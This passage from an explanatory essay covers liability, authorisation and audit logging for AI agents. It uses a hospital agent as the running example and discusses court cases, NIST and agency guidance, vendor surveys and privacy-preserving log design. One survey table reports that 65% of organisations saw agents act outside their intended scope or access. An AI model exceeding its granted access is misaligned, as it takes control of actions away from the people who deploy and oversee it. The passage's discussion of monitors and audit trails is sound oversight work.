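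If the hospital's AI agent orders the ten wheelchairs, neither the supplier nor the hospital can recover anything from the software, because it is not an agent in law and has no money. The hospital will probably have to pay if it told the supplier to accept the agent's orders. Courts could reach that result by applying apparent authority by analogy, or by treating the software as a tool and its order as the hospital's own. The difference matters if the supplier knew of the one-wheelchair limit. Apparent authority would not protect that supplier, but under the tool theory the hospital would need some other doctrine, such as mistake, to be released from the order.

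The few legal decisions so far leave much open. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, so it did not have to decide what authority a chatbot can have. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a case in which programs had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had known of the mistake, the majority looked at what that side's programmer knew. This approach works for a program with fixed rules, but the people who build a language model do not have a specific transaction like the wheelchair order in mind.

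A California statute in force since January 2026 stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not settle how the hospital, the model's developer and the supplier of a faulty tool should divide a loss, and for now contracts will determine much of that.

Hospitals can reduce the uncertainty by sending the limits with the order. A supplier that receives a credential for "one wheelchair, at most €500" can hardly claim to have relied on authority to buy ten, and the log can prove what the supplier received.

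### What official bodies ask for

The six-agency guidance is the more definite of the two main official documents. It advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out much of what the hospital's agent does. It lists excessive permissions, permissions that accumulate over time, and stolen or imitated identities among the privilege risks. Its remedies include a separate cryptographic identity for each agent, fresh proof of identity before every privileged call, and a recorded chain of grants with expiry times. It lists opaque decisions, long chains of delegation, and logs so large and repetitive that it is hard to find anything in them among the accountability risks. It recommends unified logs across agents, independent monitors that compare agents' reports with system records, and policies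 that define who is legally accountable.

It does not rank these measures or estimate their costs, and a hospital could not adopt them all at once. Its advice to start with low-risk tasks and expand slowly is probably more useful in practice than its full list.

The February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues at NIST consists mostly of questions. Two of them are about how to make agents' logs verifiable and how to tie an agent's act back to a human authorisation so that nobody can later deny it. The proposed project would cover agents inside an organisation first and leave those from untrusted outside sources for later. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. One came from two industry coalitions. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that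 they want records to distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did.

In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* drew on those comments to criticise some common shortcuts, including giving agents people's own passwords and relying on constant approval requests to establish accountability. An approval given by reflex still appears in the log as a deliberate decision. NIST followed this in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Its cybersecurity centre has published a summary of the comments and plans a demonstration with commercial products, but NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still invites feedback on the project's scope. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is a term that US agencies now use for AI.)

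Two related documents cover what happens after an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) includes collecting and retaining evidence among its ten voluntary practices, but it is mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. Neither NIST nor the courts have settled who is responsible for an agent's actions.

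### How practice compares

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, in which 70% said they now let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. These organisations have dropped some approvals, but their agents may still need approval for other actions. While 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

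The sponsor was Illumio, a security company that sells software for containing attacks, as Lagonsin (2026) notes in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*. It has an interest in such findings, and so do the sponsors of similar surveys:

| Sponsor | Finding | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Illumio | 49% can audit every action of an agent | 1,100 |
| Palo Alto Networks | 40% struggle to retrace agents' actions | not stated here |
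| Aembit | more than two thirds cannot clearly tell agents' actions from people's | 228 |
| Cequence | 65% report an agent acting outside its intended scope or access | 202 |

The other three figures come from Pogorelec's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent*, and a report by the research firm EMA that TechInformed covered. All four surveys rely on self-reports, and the gap between 84% and 49% in Illumio's survey suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording. The true share of organisations with adequate records may well be below 49%, because an organisation that can list every act by its agent may still have only short entries.

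Respondents to the Illumio survey mostly agreed that limiting what AI can reach matters more than predicting every threat. But an explicit definition of what an agent may do comes last in Zorz's list of the controls they rely on most, chosen by about a quarter. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio attributes this to friction, saying that organisations put off setting limits until they understand the agent better, and "that day rarely comes". Nandakumara would hold the business leader who approved an agent's use responsible for the outcome, and the head of security responsible for its limits and for how quickly someone can stop it. That division fits the hospital reasonably well, although the payroll office should still be responsible for its own requests.

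### The people in the log

A full log is itself sensitive. It shows that a nurse asked about sick leave three times in a month, that personnel opened a colleague's disciplinary file, and that a patient's chart needed special approval. A manager could use it to see which staff ask the agent the most basic questions, and staff who know this may stop asking.

Poor records can harm privacy too. In *I v Finland* (2008), a nurse with HIV suspected that colleagues at the hospital where they all worked had read the nurse's patient file. The system showed only the five most recent times the file had been opened, listed the department but not the person, and deleted even that once the file went back to the archive. So the nurse could not prove the claim in the Finnish courts. The European Court of Human Rights found that the state had failed to protect the nurse's private life.

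The people who open records also have a claim to privacy. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which staff at a Finnish bank had consulted a customer's data. The court held that the customer could learn when and why the staff had consulted the data, but normally not their names, unless the customer needed them to exercise legal rights. The hospital can do the same by telling patients the date and purpose of each access and keeping the names for investigators.

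The hospital can also record less. A lookup of one's own leave balance needs only a brief entry that the hospital deletes after a few weeks, while a change of bank account needs a full entry that it keeps for years. For most investigations, the last four digits of an account are enough, and an entry can refer to a medical letter by number without copying its text. Tallam would remove forbidden details before sealing an entry, since nobody can edit it afterwards without breaking the chain. Corrections go in a new entry that refers to the old one.

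Deletion is harder to reconcile with a chain. One solution is for the entry to hold only a fingerprint of the sensitive detail, H(r ‖ detail), where r is a long random number. The hospital keeps r and the detail in a separate store and deletes both when the retention period ends. The chain still verifies, but nobody can recover the detail from it. If the fingerprint did not include r, anyone could find four missing digits by computing the fingerprints of all 10,000 possibilities. It is less certain that the law would consider the detail erased while its fingerprint remains, particularly if other fields in the entry still identify the person.

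Access to the log needs the same four checks as access to payroll. An investigator looking into employee 2291's wages should get a grant to read entries about that account since 12 November, and the log should record that the investigator read them. The central agent should not be able to search the log on its own, because access to everyone's entries would give it much of the information that its other permissions are limited to withhold.
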